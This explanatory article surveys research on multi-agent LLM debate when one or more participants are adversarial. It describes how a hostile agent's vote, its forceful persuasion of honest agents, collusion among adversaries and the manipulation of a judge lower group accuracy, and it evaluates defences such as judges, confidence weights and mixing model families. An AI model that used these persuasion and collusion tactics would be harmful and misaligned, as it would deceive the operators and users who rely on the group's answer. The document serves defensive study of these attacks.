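# Defending LLM debate against adversarial agents: judge voting, confidence weighting and token caps

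## How LLM debate reaches an answer and what an adversary can do

Multi-agent debate produces one answer from several large language models (LLMs). Each model, or agent, answers a question alone, reads what the others wrote, and may then change its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, an aggregation rule, usually a vote, turns their answers into a single group answer. Developers use debate to raise accuracy on mathematics, factual questions and other tasks where one model may catch another's mistake.

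The method relies on every agent trying to answer correctly. An operator who uses agents from several suppliers, or lets them read untrusted documents, cannot be sure that they all are, and one agent arguing for a wrong answer can lower the whole group's accuracy. To limit the damage, researchers have proposed changes to the protocol such as judges, weighted votes, message filters and length limits.

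### The standard protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version of debate that most later work starts from. One of its examples comes from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A cube has a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six face numbers add up to: (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 or (D) 31? The answer is D. Adding the numbers on each pair of opposite faces gives three sums, and the product of these sums equals the total of the corner numbers. Since 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, the face numbers add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

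Three agents, all copies of the same model, first answered independently and chose A, C and D. A vote at that point would have ended in a three-way tie. The software then sent each agent the other two agents' solutions and reasoning, and asked it to take that reasoning as advice and update its answer. All three now chose D. If they had still disagreed, the software could have run another round in the same way with the revised answers.

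Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. Their agents almost always converged on one answer, though sometimes a wrong one. Debates that do not converge need a rule for choosing the group's answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) both use a majority vote, which selects the option with the most votes in the last round. With four options, the winner may have less than half the votes, and ties need a separate rule.

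Papers count rounds differently. Amayuelas and colleagues count the independent answers as round one, so their three rounds contain two exchanges of messages. Other papers count those answers as round zero.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

In the first results, Du and colleagues reported 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems with debate, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On MMLU, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, but the test used only a hundred questions and each figure had an uncertainty of more than four points.

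Later work attributes much of the gain to the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared a vote over five agents' first answers with the same agents' result after debating. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% as a single agent, 73.8% after a two-round debate in which each agent read all the others' responses, and 76.9% with a vote and no debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%.

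They also offer a mathematical account. Suppose each agent puts some weight on every option and picks an option with probability equal to that option's share of the total weight. In each round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own last one, and adds one unit of weight to an option for each answer that favours it. If the answers it reads are on average exactly as likely to be right as its own, its expected share of weight on the right option does not change. This process is a martingale, meaning that individual debates can move towards or away from the right answer but the average across debates stays the same. In the experiments, the agents' mean accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

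An adversary breaks the condition behind that theorem, and in the same model this lowers the weight honest agents are expected to put on the right option. If two honest agents each start with three units of weight, 60% of it on the right option, their expected share stays at 60% when they debate only each other. If a third participant always gives a wrong answer, an honest agent's expected share falls to (1.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0) / 6, or 50%, after one exchange and to about 44% after two, and it keeps falling with further exchanges.

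A vote over five answers also takes less compute than a debate among five agents, so a fair test gives both the same budget. Ferreira and colleagues did this with 23 open-weight models on four automatically scored tasks. A single agent averaged 80.4%, three agents debating for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8%. The debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (words or parts of words) because agents repeatedly reread one another's answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 980 matched budgets. Voting over independent answers equalled or beat debate at 93% of them, while debate was significantly better at 0.5%. The gap was widest at small budgets. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

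The finding has exceptions. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested agents on logic puzzles about who is lying. On the smallest puzzles, the group's accuracy rose from 17.33% in its first vote to 69.33% after debate. However, the paper did not compare debate with a larger vote that used as much compute. Its default team also mixed stronger and weaker models, so the weaker ones could learn from the stronger ones. Both outcomes are possible in theory. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions.

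This makes a plain vote over independent answers the baseline that a defended debate has to beat. Voting this way skips the exchange between agents, which often adds little, so an adversary has no chance to persuade the others.

### The adversary and its two means of influence

The adversary is one participant that argues and votes for a chosen wrong answer. An honest agent is any participant that tries to answer correctly, whether or not it succeeds. The adversary sees what the other agents see, sends messages as they do, and has one vote. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) hold it to the same length limit and output format as the honest agents, so that it cannot gain influence by writing more.

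Amayuelas and colleagues report a debate in which an adversary changed the majority answer by persuading only one agent. The question asks why programs written in C and C++ are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The correct option, A, is that standard functions do not check string boundaries. The experimenters assigned the adversary option B, a missing check on external memory. Both honest agents first answered A, so A led by two votes to one. After reading the adversary's case, one of them decided that B was the more encompassing explanation and switched, while the other stayed with A, so B then led by two votes to one.

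The adversary needed both of those votes. It cast one itself and won the other by persuading an honest agent. Voting and persuasion call for different remedies, because an operator who forbids all communication still leaves the adversary its vote, while one who throws out the adversary's final vote still counts the honest agent's switched vote for B.

Persuasion can also work without getting any honest agent to adopt the wrong answer. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three of five agents insisted on the wrong film title. The two honest agents started with the right title but ended by calling the question inconclusive or ambiguous, so the right answer lost their support.

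The adversary does not control the software that runs the debate. Liu and colleagues separately tested a compromised orchestrator, the component that hands out the task and announces the result, and it produced the wrong answer every time. Changing what the agents send or read does not help against this attack. The adversary is also more limited than the Byzantine agent of distributed computing, which may behave in any way, such as sending contradictory messages to different recipients.

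An honest agent that is wrong can do similar harm. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that, in one panel of three copies of a small model, the correct agent gave way to incorrect peer reasoning in 35–40% of the cases where the agents had first disagreed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that all-honest teams of ten small models also abandoned correct reasoning after reading their peers, at rates of up to 70%. But arguments can correct an honest agent, and its errors vary from question to question. Amayuelas and colleagues remind their adversary after each round to keep its answer, so that the other agents' arguments don't change it.

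When a debate has several adversaries, they can coordinate. Liu and colleagues compared colluding adversaries, which all push the same wrong answer, with independent ones that each pick their own. With three adversaries among five agents, collusion turned 28.30% of previously correct group answers wrong, compared with 11.32% for independent adversaries. The colluders did not win every time, as they would have under a plain majority vote, because an LLM orchestrator read the final responses and their evidence before deciding. Defences that work against one adversary therefore need a separate test against colluders, who can form a majority without persuading any other agent.

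### Measuring damage and repair

*Group accuracy* is the share of questions on which the aggregation rule returns the right answer. *Honest agents' accuracy* is the share of the honest agents' final answers that are right. A drop in group accuracy does not by itself show that honest agents changed their answers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, three colluders made more than a quarter of the group answers wrong, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

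Amayuelas and colleagues measure persuasion by tracking how group accuracy and the share of other agents that agree with the adversary change from the first round to the last. Falling accuracy and rising agreement together suggest persuasion. Because the adversary already votes in the first round, these changes leave out the damage from its initial vote. Measuring the total damage requires running the same debate again with an honest agent in the adversary's place.

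The *flip rate* isolates lost right answers. Nilayam and colleagues take the questions that all honest agents first got right and count those on which at least one honest agent ends up wrong:

flip rate = (questions all honest agents first got right − questions they all still have right at the end) / questions all honest agents first got right

If the honest agents all start right on 200 questions and all remain right on 150, the flip rate is 25%. The measure does not count errors that the debate corrected, and it depends on panel size, since more honest agents means more chances for one of them to switch to a wrong answer.

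The flip rate also needs to be compared with the rate in panels where every agent is honest. With Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics problems, Nilayam and colleagues measured a flip rate of 13.6% in panels with no adversary and 30.8% when one of the three agents was an adversary built on the same model. With GPT-4.1 the rates were 8.7% and 9.1%, so nearly all of that model's flipping would have happened without an adversary.

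*Recovery* is the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores:

recovery = (defended accuracy − attacked accuracy) / (unattacked accuracy − attacked accuracy)

If a group scores 70% unattacked, 40% attacked and 55% defended, the defence regains 15 of the 30 points lost, so recovery is one half. Recovery is negative if the defence lowers the score further, and it can exceed 1 if the defence also corrects mistakes unrelated to the attack. The measure is unreliable when the attack lowers the score only slightly. After a two-point loss, for example, a chance change of one point in the defended score changes recovery by one half. Recovery also leaves out the defence's drawbacks when no adversary is present, which an operator has to measure separately.

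### Where a protocol can change

A designer can change what agents may send, what they read, or how the protocol counts their answers.

Caps mainly limit what an adversary can send to other agents and do not restrict its vote. A token cap limits how much text an agent may generate, and a cap on rounds limits how many times an adversary can argue for its answer.

Some defenses change what agents read or how they respond to it. Filters can remove or mask suspect messages, sparser networks can let each agent read messages from only some of the others, and training can make agents more resistant to persuasion. If these defenses work, the adversary doesn't sway the honest agents' votes, but it still casts its own vote.

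Judges and confidence weights change how the final answer is chosen. A judge is a model outside the debate that reads the answers or arguments and picks or scores them. It can overrule a wrong majority, but it is also exposed to the adversary's arguments. A confidence-weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to a confidence or reliability score. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which such weights did slightly better than a plain majority vote after the researchers calibrated them, meaning that they adjusted stated confidence towards how often the answers were actually right. But if the agents report their own scores, the adversary can report any score it likes, and other agents who see that score have one more reason to accept the wrong answer.

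## How one adversary defeats a majority vote

Even when the agents never read one another's answers, the adversary still has its own vote, and how much harm that vote does depends on the number of agents.

### The cost of one hostile vote

Take a question with two options, and honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. A panel of n agents, with n odd, gets the answer right when at least (n + 1)/2 of them do. The binomial formula gives the probability of that:

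P(all honest) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here p is the chance that one agent is right, k is the number of right votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n agents are right. For three agents with p = 0.7, the sum has one term for exactly two right votes and one for three: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784.

If an adversary takes one of the seats, the group still needs (n + 1)/2 right votes, but only n − 1 agents can supply them:

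P(one adversary) = Σ C(n − 1, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n − 1

In a panel of three, both honest agents now have to be right, which happens with probability 0.7² = 0.49. In a panel of five, at least three of the four honest agents have to be right, which happens with probability 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 0.652. In a panel of seven, at least four of the six honest agents have to be right.

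| Agents | All honest | One adversary | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 13.0 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.6% | 9.5 |

A single honest agent scores 70%, which is better than an attacked vote with three or five seats. An attacked panel needs nine seats to do better than a vote among three honest agents.

The loss shrinks because one vote seldom decides a large panel. The honest agent that the adversary displaced would have mattered only when it was right and the others split evenly. An even split among the others happens 42% of the time in a panel of three, 26% in a panel of five and 19% in a panel of seven, and multiplying by 0.7 gives the losses in the table. Amayuelas and colleagues do the same sum for three agents that are right 80% of the time and get a fall from 89.6% to 64.0%. (Their general formula, as printed,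 starts the sum one vote too low for odd panels, but their worked examples use the right threshold.)

Even a perfect detector would not recover all of the lost accuracy. If an operator spots the adversary every time, deletes its vote and settles ties among the rest by a coin toss, a panel of three reaches 70.0% accuracy, a panel of five 78.4% and a panel of seven 83.7%. This recovers 71% of the loss in each case, or 1/(2p) in general, because deleting the adversary's vote does not replace it with an honest one. To recover more, a defence has to get more out of the remaining honest agents than a plain vote does.

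### Why more agents should help

The rise in the all-honest column is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. If voters choose between two options, one of them right, and each voter independently has the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, then the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes in a large group settles near p, which is more than half.

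One adversary doesn't change the limit, because it lowers the expected share of right votes only from p to p(n − 1)/n, a difference that vanishes as n grows. To keep that share below half in a large panel, hostile agents need more than a fixed fraction of the seats, 1 − 1/(2p), which is 28.6% when p is 0.7. By this arithmetic, an operator who fears a single adversary can offset its effect by adding honest agents.

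Majority voting is vulnerable when voters' errors are not independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who don't communicate can still err together if they rely on the same evidence or way of thinking. Language models have a great deal in common. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared the stock calls of three models from different companies, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent, but the correlation between their errors was 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models is worth about two independent votes.

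Shared errors of this kind hurt an honest panel, but they actually make it harder for a lone adversary to outvote. In a panel of three, the attacked vote comes out right when both honest agents are right. If ρ is the correlation between them, the chance of that is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

which for p = 0.7 rises from 49% with independent agents to 70% with identical ones. Two copies that always agree cannot be split by one hostile vote. The first-round answers that Amayuelas and colleagues recorded fit this. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, two honest copies of GPT-3.5 were each right about 55% of the time. If they had been independent, both would have been right on 31% of the questions. The group, adversary included, scored 47.2%. Lucky ties and an adversary that sometimes slipped and gave the right answer may account for part of the difference.

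So the reason dilution fails must be what happens after the honest agents read the adversary's messages, not the errors they started with.

### When honest agents copy the adversary

A standard model of influence in voting theory adds an opinion leader, whom each voter copies with some probability and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out a jury theorem for this case. Write Δp for the margin by which voters, left to themselves, favour the right option over any other. The group's accuracy still approaches 1 as it grows, however bad the leader's judgement, provided that the probability of copying stays below

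Δp / (1 + Δp)

Voters who are right 70% of the time on two options have a margin of 0.4, so the limit is 0.4/1.4, or 28.6%. This matches the share of hostile seats above because an honest agent that copies the adversary adds a wrong vote, as a second adversary would.

The next table adds this to the earlier calculation. The adversary votes and also persuades a fixed proportion of the honest agents (the copying rate), so each honest agent is right with probability 0.7 × (1 − copying rate).

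| Copying rate | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 74.4% | approaches 100% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 52.8% | 60.6% | approaches 100% |
| 20% | 31.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% | approaches 100% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 29.8% | 32.5% | approaches 0% |

At a copying rate of 20%, seven agents do worse than three agents that cannot see the adversary's answers. Above 28.6%, no number of agents is enough. Whether dilution works therefore depends on whether the copying rate falls as the panel grows. It might fall because the adversary becomes one voice among many, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

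### Five models against an adversary

In an early experiment, Amayuelas and colleagues had three copies of the same model debate for three rounds, with one copy acting as the adversary. The questions came from TruthfulQA, MMLU (a collection of exams), MedMCQA (medical entrance questions) and Scalr (US Supreme Court cases). Each test used 100 questions and was repeated five times. Final group accuracy was about 10 to almost 40 points lower than in all-honest debates, and GPT-4o held up best.

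The changes from the first round to the last exclude the loss caused by the adversary's own vote. They ranged as follows across the four question sets.

| Model | Change in group accuracy (points) | Change in agreement with the adversary (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 to −20.0 | +27.5 to +40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 to −12.2 | +32.9 to +42.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 to −9.2 | +17.7 to +29.9 |
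| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 to −8.6 | +9.8 to +23.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 to +8.8 | −10.4 to −4.7 |

The exchange sharply reduced accuracy for four of the five models. With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 61.6% to 33.5% over two exchanges. The 28.6% limit does not apply exactly because these questions have four options, but adding a few more voters would fall well short of offsetting a loss this large.

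GPT-4o does resist the adversary, but the table somewhat overstates how much, because the GPT-4o adversary also followed its instructions less consistently. On MMLU it gave the right answer to 33% of the questions in the first round, despite its instructions, and still to 16% in the last, so some of the fall in agreement came from the adversary abandoning right answers. Scalr gives better evidence of resistance. The adversary there was right on only 3% of questions by the end, and the honest agents still improved from 70.0% to 74.9%. GPT-4o resisted less well when the experimenters selected the adversary's most convincing arguments. Its group accuracy on TruthfulQA then fell by 5 points over the debate, whereas it had risen by 2.6 points without this selection.

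The experiment then varied the number of rounds and agents, both on TruthfulQA. Accuracy did not recover in up to nine rounds, and agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Accuracy rose as panels grew from two agents to six, starting near zero with one honest agent and one adversary, but it fell by about the same proportion from round to round at every size. In terms of the copying model, adding agents diluted the adversary's vote but left its persuasion rate roughly unchanged. The result does not rule out a weaker influence in panels much larger than six.

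In debates with no adversary, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also found that adding agents improved accuracy more than adding rounds, which helped little. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on a mathematics benchmark and from 66.6% to 70.2% on one that combines mathematics with images. These gains of three to four points are small compared with the losses that Amayuelas and colleagues measured.

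### One seat, filled by a helper or an adversary

Since adding copies of the same model does so little, an operator might add a different model instead, but this could also let in an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues measured both the benefit and the risk by replacing one agent in a panel of three and observing the two unchanged agents.

They follow each honest agent's answer from one round to the next and compute two rates:

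revision rate = answers that changed / all answers

harmful-revision rate = changes that ended in a wrong answer / all changes

A switch from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful, so weak agents can have a very high harmful-revision rate even without an adversary. Both rates come from the first exchange, when the only new information an agent has is its peers' first answers.

Of the three matched panels, the first has three copies of the same model, the second includes an honest agent from another model family, and the third includes a hostile version of that agent. The hostile agent argued for a wrong answer prepared in advance and had the same token budget as the other agents (4,096 tokens per round on the hard mathematics problems). The debates ran for five rounds, including the round of independent answers, and the experimenters repeated each debate three times. Final accuracy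 in the table covers only the original agents.

| Original agents and task | Third seat | Revision rate | Harmful-revision rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | same model | 12.3% | 89.1% | 41.8% |
| | honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71.1% |
| | hostile gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | same model | 17.9% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
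| | honest gpt-oss-120b | 20.6% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| | hostile gpt-oss-120b | 18.4% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 1B, school arithmetic | same model | 38.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| | honest Gemma 2B | 42.9% | 74.9% | 43.7% |
| | hostile Gemma 2B | 48.6% | 86.8% | 33.2% |

The Llama-70B agents started at about 44% in all three panels. They stayed close to that level when they debated only among themselves. With the honest newcomer, they rose to 70% after one exchange and stayed there. With the hostile newcomer, they fell more gradually, to 34% after one exchange and 24% after two, then levelled off near 22%.

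The harmful-revision rate doesn't reflect most of this damage. It was 89.1% in the uniform panel and 90.0% in the hostile one, because nearly every change was already for the worse. The adversary made the agents change their answers far more often, so changes that ended wrong rose from 11.0% to 39.8% of all answers.

This matters for the paper's advice to operators. Suppose the newcomer is hostile with probability q. An honest newcomer lowers the harmful-revision rate by some amount, the bonus, and a hostile one raises it by another, the penalty. Adding it pays on average as long as

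q < bonus / (bonus + penalty)

For Llama-70B the bonus is 53.9 points and the penalty only 0.9, so Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability of 98.4%. They get 87.6% for GPT-4.1 and 76.5% for the small models. These thresholds are hard to believe, because they imply that an operator should add a foreign model even when it is almost certainly hostile, though such a model can halve the agents' accuracy. The penalty is tiny because the rate used to measure it had no room to rise. If final accuracy is used instead, the Llama-70B bonus is 29.3 points and the penalty 20.0, and the break-even probability drops to 59%. For the small models it drops to 34%. For GPT-4.1 it is 96%, but only because the hostile agent lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Nilayam and colleagues note that the threshold falls further if a new error does more harm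 than a missed correction.

GPT-4.1's average results show almost no effect from the attack, but some individual answers changed. In a separate comparison with an adversary of its own family, 78 answers ended right in the clean panel and wrong in the attacked one, while another 78 ended wrong in the clean panel and right in the attacked one. The adversary blocked some corrections but also stopped some agents from abandoning right answers. The quality of its argument made little difference. Across four versions of the hostile message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate derivation, the flip rate varied between 5.4% and 10.0% with no clear trend. Errors in mathematics are easy to check, so subtler falsehoods on other subjects could still have a larger effect.

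### A different model as a defence

The same paper tests a panel that already contains an adversary. The adversary runs on the same model as the two honest agents, and the operator replaces one of those two with an honest agent from another model family. On hard mathematics with Llama-70B, the replacement cut the flip rate from 30.8% to 6.1%, less than half the rate in the panel with no adversary. With GPT-4.1, it cut the rate from 9.1% to 5.4%. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, the adversary raised GPT-4.1's flip rate from 0.4% to 7.3%, and the replacement lowered it to 2.6%.

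These figures probably overstate how well the remaining original agent was protected. The flip rate covers all honest agents, which after the replacement include the newcomer, gpt-oss-120b. If gpt-oss-120b rarely abandons a right answer, the rate falls even if the Llama agent is as easy to sway as before. The matched panels do not have this problem, and their Llama agents clearly did better alongside an honest newcomer, but those panels had no adversary.

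It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from using a different model family and how much from using a stronger model. Nilayam and colleagues did not test a stronger model from the same family or an equally weak one from another. The Llama-70B agents gained the most. They started at 44% and rose 26 points after one exchange with a peer that evidently had a good deal of knowledge they lacked.

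*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) suggests that an agent's strength matters. In its debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, with no adversary, a weak honest agent from another model family did the kind of damage expected from a hostile one. On MMLU, three Llama agents scored 57.8% after debate. When a Mistral agent replaced one of them, the group scored 43.6% after debate, 8 points below the same mixed group's vote before debate.

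Model diversity seems to help in its own right. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates with up to 30 agents and estimated how many independent answers each panel was worth. For thirty copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate levelled off at about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic with open answers. Only mixing model families raised this limit, even though the models were similar in size. Changing the number of rounds or the number of peers each agent read did not. The evidence suggests that an operator's safest option is to add a model that is different from those already on the panel and at least as good.

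### Three agents, one opinion

The collapse that Bertalanič and Fortuna describe has two causes, shared errors at the start and conformity during the debate. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separate them with a control. Three copies of a model either debated or spent the same number of rounds reconsidering their own answers without seeing anyone else's. There was no adversary. For each round the experimenters estimated the correlation ρ between the agents being right, and turned it into a number of effectively independent voters:

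effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The three agents count as three independent votes when ρ = 0, but as one vote when ρ = 1, because they are then always right or wrong together.

On questions where the agents initially disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9. When agents only reconsidered their own answers, 1.70 to 2.10 effective voters remained. Most of the loss of independence therefore came from agents reading one another's answers, and after debate the two extra agents added almost nothing to the vote.

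Debate improved accuracy only slightly as the agents converged. After three rounds, it scored 1.2 points higher than a vote over the first answers for two of the models and 0.5 points higher for the third, where the gain was statistically unclear. All three agents also agreed on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than in the control. Debate mostly reinforced the initial majority's answer. When a two-to-one split ended in unanimity, the agents settled on that answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

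These conditions make an adversary's job easier, although Batra and colleagues did not include one. Consider again agents that are right 70% of the time on two options. In an honest panel of three, an agent with the right answer finds both others against it 9% of the time. If one of the others is an adversary, this happens whenever the remaining honest agent is wrong, which is 30% of the time. The adversary more than triples the chance that a correct agent stands alone, even before it persuades anyone. Wynn and colleagues found that agents are most likely to give up a right answer when they stand alone. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these switches.

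The honest agent often yields to its peers before it has done any reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' messages and forced them to answer. Of the agents that later changed their answers, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. The explanation such an agent then writes may read like a fresh check of the problem, even though the agent had already decided.

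### Counting votes after the damage

This limits what an aggregation rule can do at the end of a debate. In a panel of two honest agents and one adversary, a majority for the right answer needs both honest votes. Except when a tie happens to be broken in favor of the right answer, the group cannot be right more often than the honest agents are on average. In the hostile Llama-70B panel that average was 21.8%, so a majority vote could not have scored higher.

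A better voting rule would have had limited benefit. Even a rule that picked the right answer whenever at least one honest agent still held it, against two wrong votes, would have been right on at most 43.6% of the questions. The two honest agents were each right 21.8% of the time, so the rule would reach that ceiling only if they were never right on the same question. With the honest newcomer, the same agents had reached 71.1%. On at least 56.4% of the questions, no agent on the panel still held the right answer at the final vote, so no reweighting of the votes could have produced it.

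The other agents give their first answers before the adversary can influence them. When GPT-3.5 debated TruthfulQA questions in the experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, a majority vote over the first-round answers, including the adversary's, was 47.2% accurate, and a vote over the last round was 21.6% accurate. Counting the first answers instead of the last ones would have more than doubled the group's accuracy. The same policy would have lowered accuracy for GPT-4o on the legal questions, where the vote rose from 58.1% to 66.9% during the debate despite the adversary.

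## Letting a judge decide

When a judge chooses the group's answer, the adversary has no vote. The judge can pick an answer with one supporter over an answer with two. The group's accuracy depends on how well the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, and the adversary can tailor its arguments to the judge.

### What a judge reads

In the simplest design, the agents debate as usual, then a judge reads the question and the full exchange and picks a winner. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses GPT-4o as such a judge for a baseline. The model is instructed to go by the quality of the reasoning and ignore the number of votes, and it returns only an answer.

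A judge can also score each argument. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini to rate every agent from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, including factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments. If all the agents agree after the first round, the debate ends without the judge. Otherwise the software averages the scores of the agents behind each answer, and the answer with the highest average leads. The agents then revise their arguments and the judge scores them again. An answer that leads both times wins. If the lead changes or the top scores tie, a majority vote decides.

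Averaging the scores removes any advantage from having more supporters. Suppose two honest agents back the right answer with arguments that score 32 and 24, and the adversary's argument scores 29. The right answer averages 28 and loses, although it has more supporters and the best single argument. Adding the scores instead would give it 56 against 29, so it would win. But every extra supporter would then raise an answer's total, which would bring back much of what makes a vote vulnerable.

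In a jury, several judges read the same material and each casts a vote. An adversary in the debate then has to persuade more than half of them. But if the operator gets judges from outside suppliers, an adversary may also be one of the judges.

What the judge reads determines where an adversary in the debate can act.

| The judge reads | What it can go by | Where the adversary can act |
|---|---|---|
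| Final answers only | Its own knowledge | On the honest agents, during the debate |
| First answers with their reasoning | Its own knowledge and the reasoning | On the judge, through its own argument |
| The whole exchange | Also the agents' objections and changes of mind | On the honest agents and on the judge |

### How good the judge has to be

A judge that can choose only among the answers shown is right when two things happen. The right answer has to be among them, which has probability c, and the judge then has to pick it, which has probability s. The group's accuracy is therefore

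accuracy = c × s

In the earlier example, two honest agents are each right 70% of the time, independently, and one adversary is always wrong. The right answer is missing only when both honest agents are wrong, so c = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The attacked majority vote scored 49%, so the judge does better when s exceeds 0.49/0.91, or about 54%. To match the unattacked vote's 78.4%, the judge needs s = 0.784/0.91, or about 86%. A judge with s = 70% would reach 63.7%, which is better than the attacked vote but worse than the 70% from a single honest agent.

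Larger panels change these requirements.

| Agents, one of them hostile | c | s needed to match the attacked vote | s needed to match the all-honest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.0% | 53.8% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 65.7% | 84.4% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 74.5% | 87.5% |

Extra honest agents make it almost certain that at least one agent has the right answer, but they also make voting more accurate, so it is harder for a judge to beat. A mediocre judge is therefore most useful with a panel of three agents.

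The figure for s combines two rather different tasks. In the panel of three, both honest agents are right on 49% of questions, and the judge only has to avoid being talked out of a correct majority. On another 42%, one honest agent is right and the judge has to side with it against two wrong answers. Writing s₂ and s₁ for the judge's success on these two kinds of question,

accuracy = 0.49 × s₂ + 0.42 × s₁

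The judge beats the vote when it gains more on the split questions than it loses on the others, which happens when 0.42 × s₁ is greater than 0.49 × (1 − s₂). If it never overturns a correct majority, it needs to settle only 70% of the split questions correctly to regain 78.4% accuracy. Arbiters that override a majority only in selected cases are attractive for this reason.

All of this assumes that the honest agents keep their first answers. If persuasion lowers c to 60%, even a perfect judge scores at most 60% and cannot restore the unattacked accuracy. In Nilayam and colleagues' hostile Llama-70B panel, the right answer survived to the end on at most 43.6% of questions. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) notes the same limit in a system that turns word problems into optimization models. When both candidate solutions were wrong, a judge could only select a wrong one, but debating teams could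 sometimes still correct themselves.

The limit does not apply to a judge that may write its own answer. Its accuracy becomes c × s + (1 − c) × t, where t is the chance that it finds the right answer when no agent has proposed it. But t depends only on what the judge can work out alone, and a judge with a high t may not need the debate.

### When the judge believes the adversary

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) studied how well a judge resists a persuasive falsehood. For each question in TruthfulQA, one agent received the right answer and explained it in neutral terms, while another received a false answer and argued for it forcefully, without admitting doubt. Neither agent could reply to the other. A judge built on the same model read both texts in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment covered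 five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and word limits from 30 to 300.

Besides counting the judge's errors, they weighted each one by the judge's confidence:

weighted error rate = total confidence on the questions the judge got wrong / total confidence on all questions

A judge's confidence is its stated rating, as a fraction of 5, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. If a judge is wrong at that confidence on one question and right at a confidence of 0.5 on three others, its plain error rate is 25%, and weighting each answer by confidence raises the rate to 33%. A weighted rate above the plain one means the judge is more confident, on average, when it is wrong than when it is right, which is a warning to operators who plan to trust it when its confidence is high.

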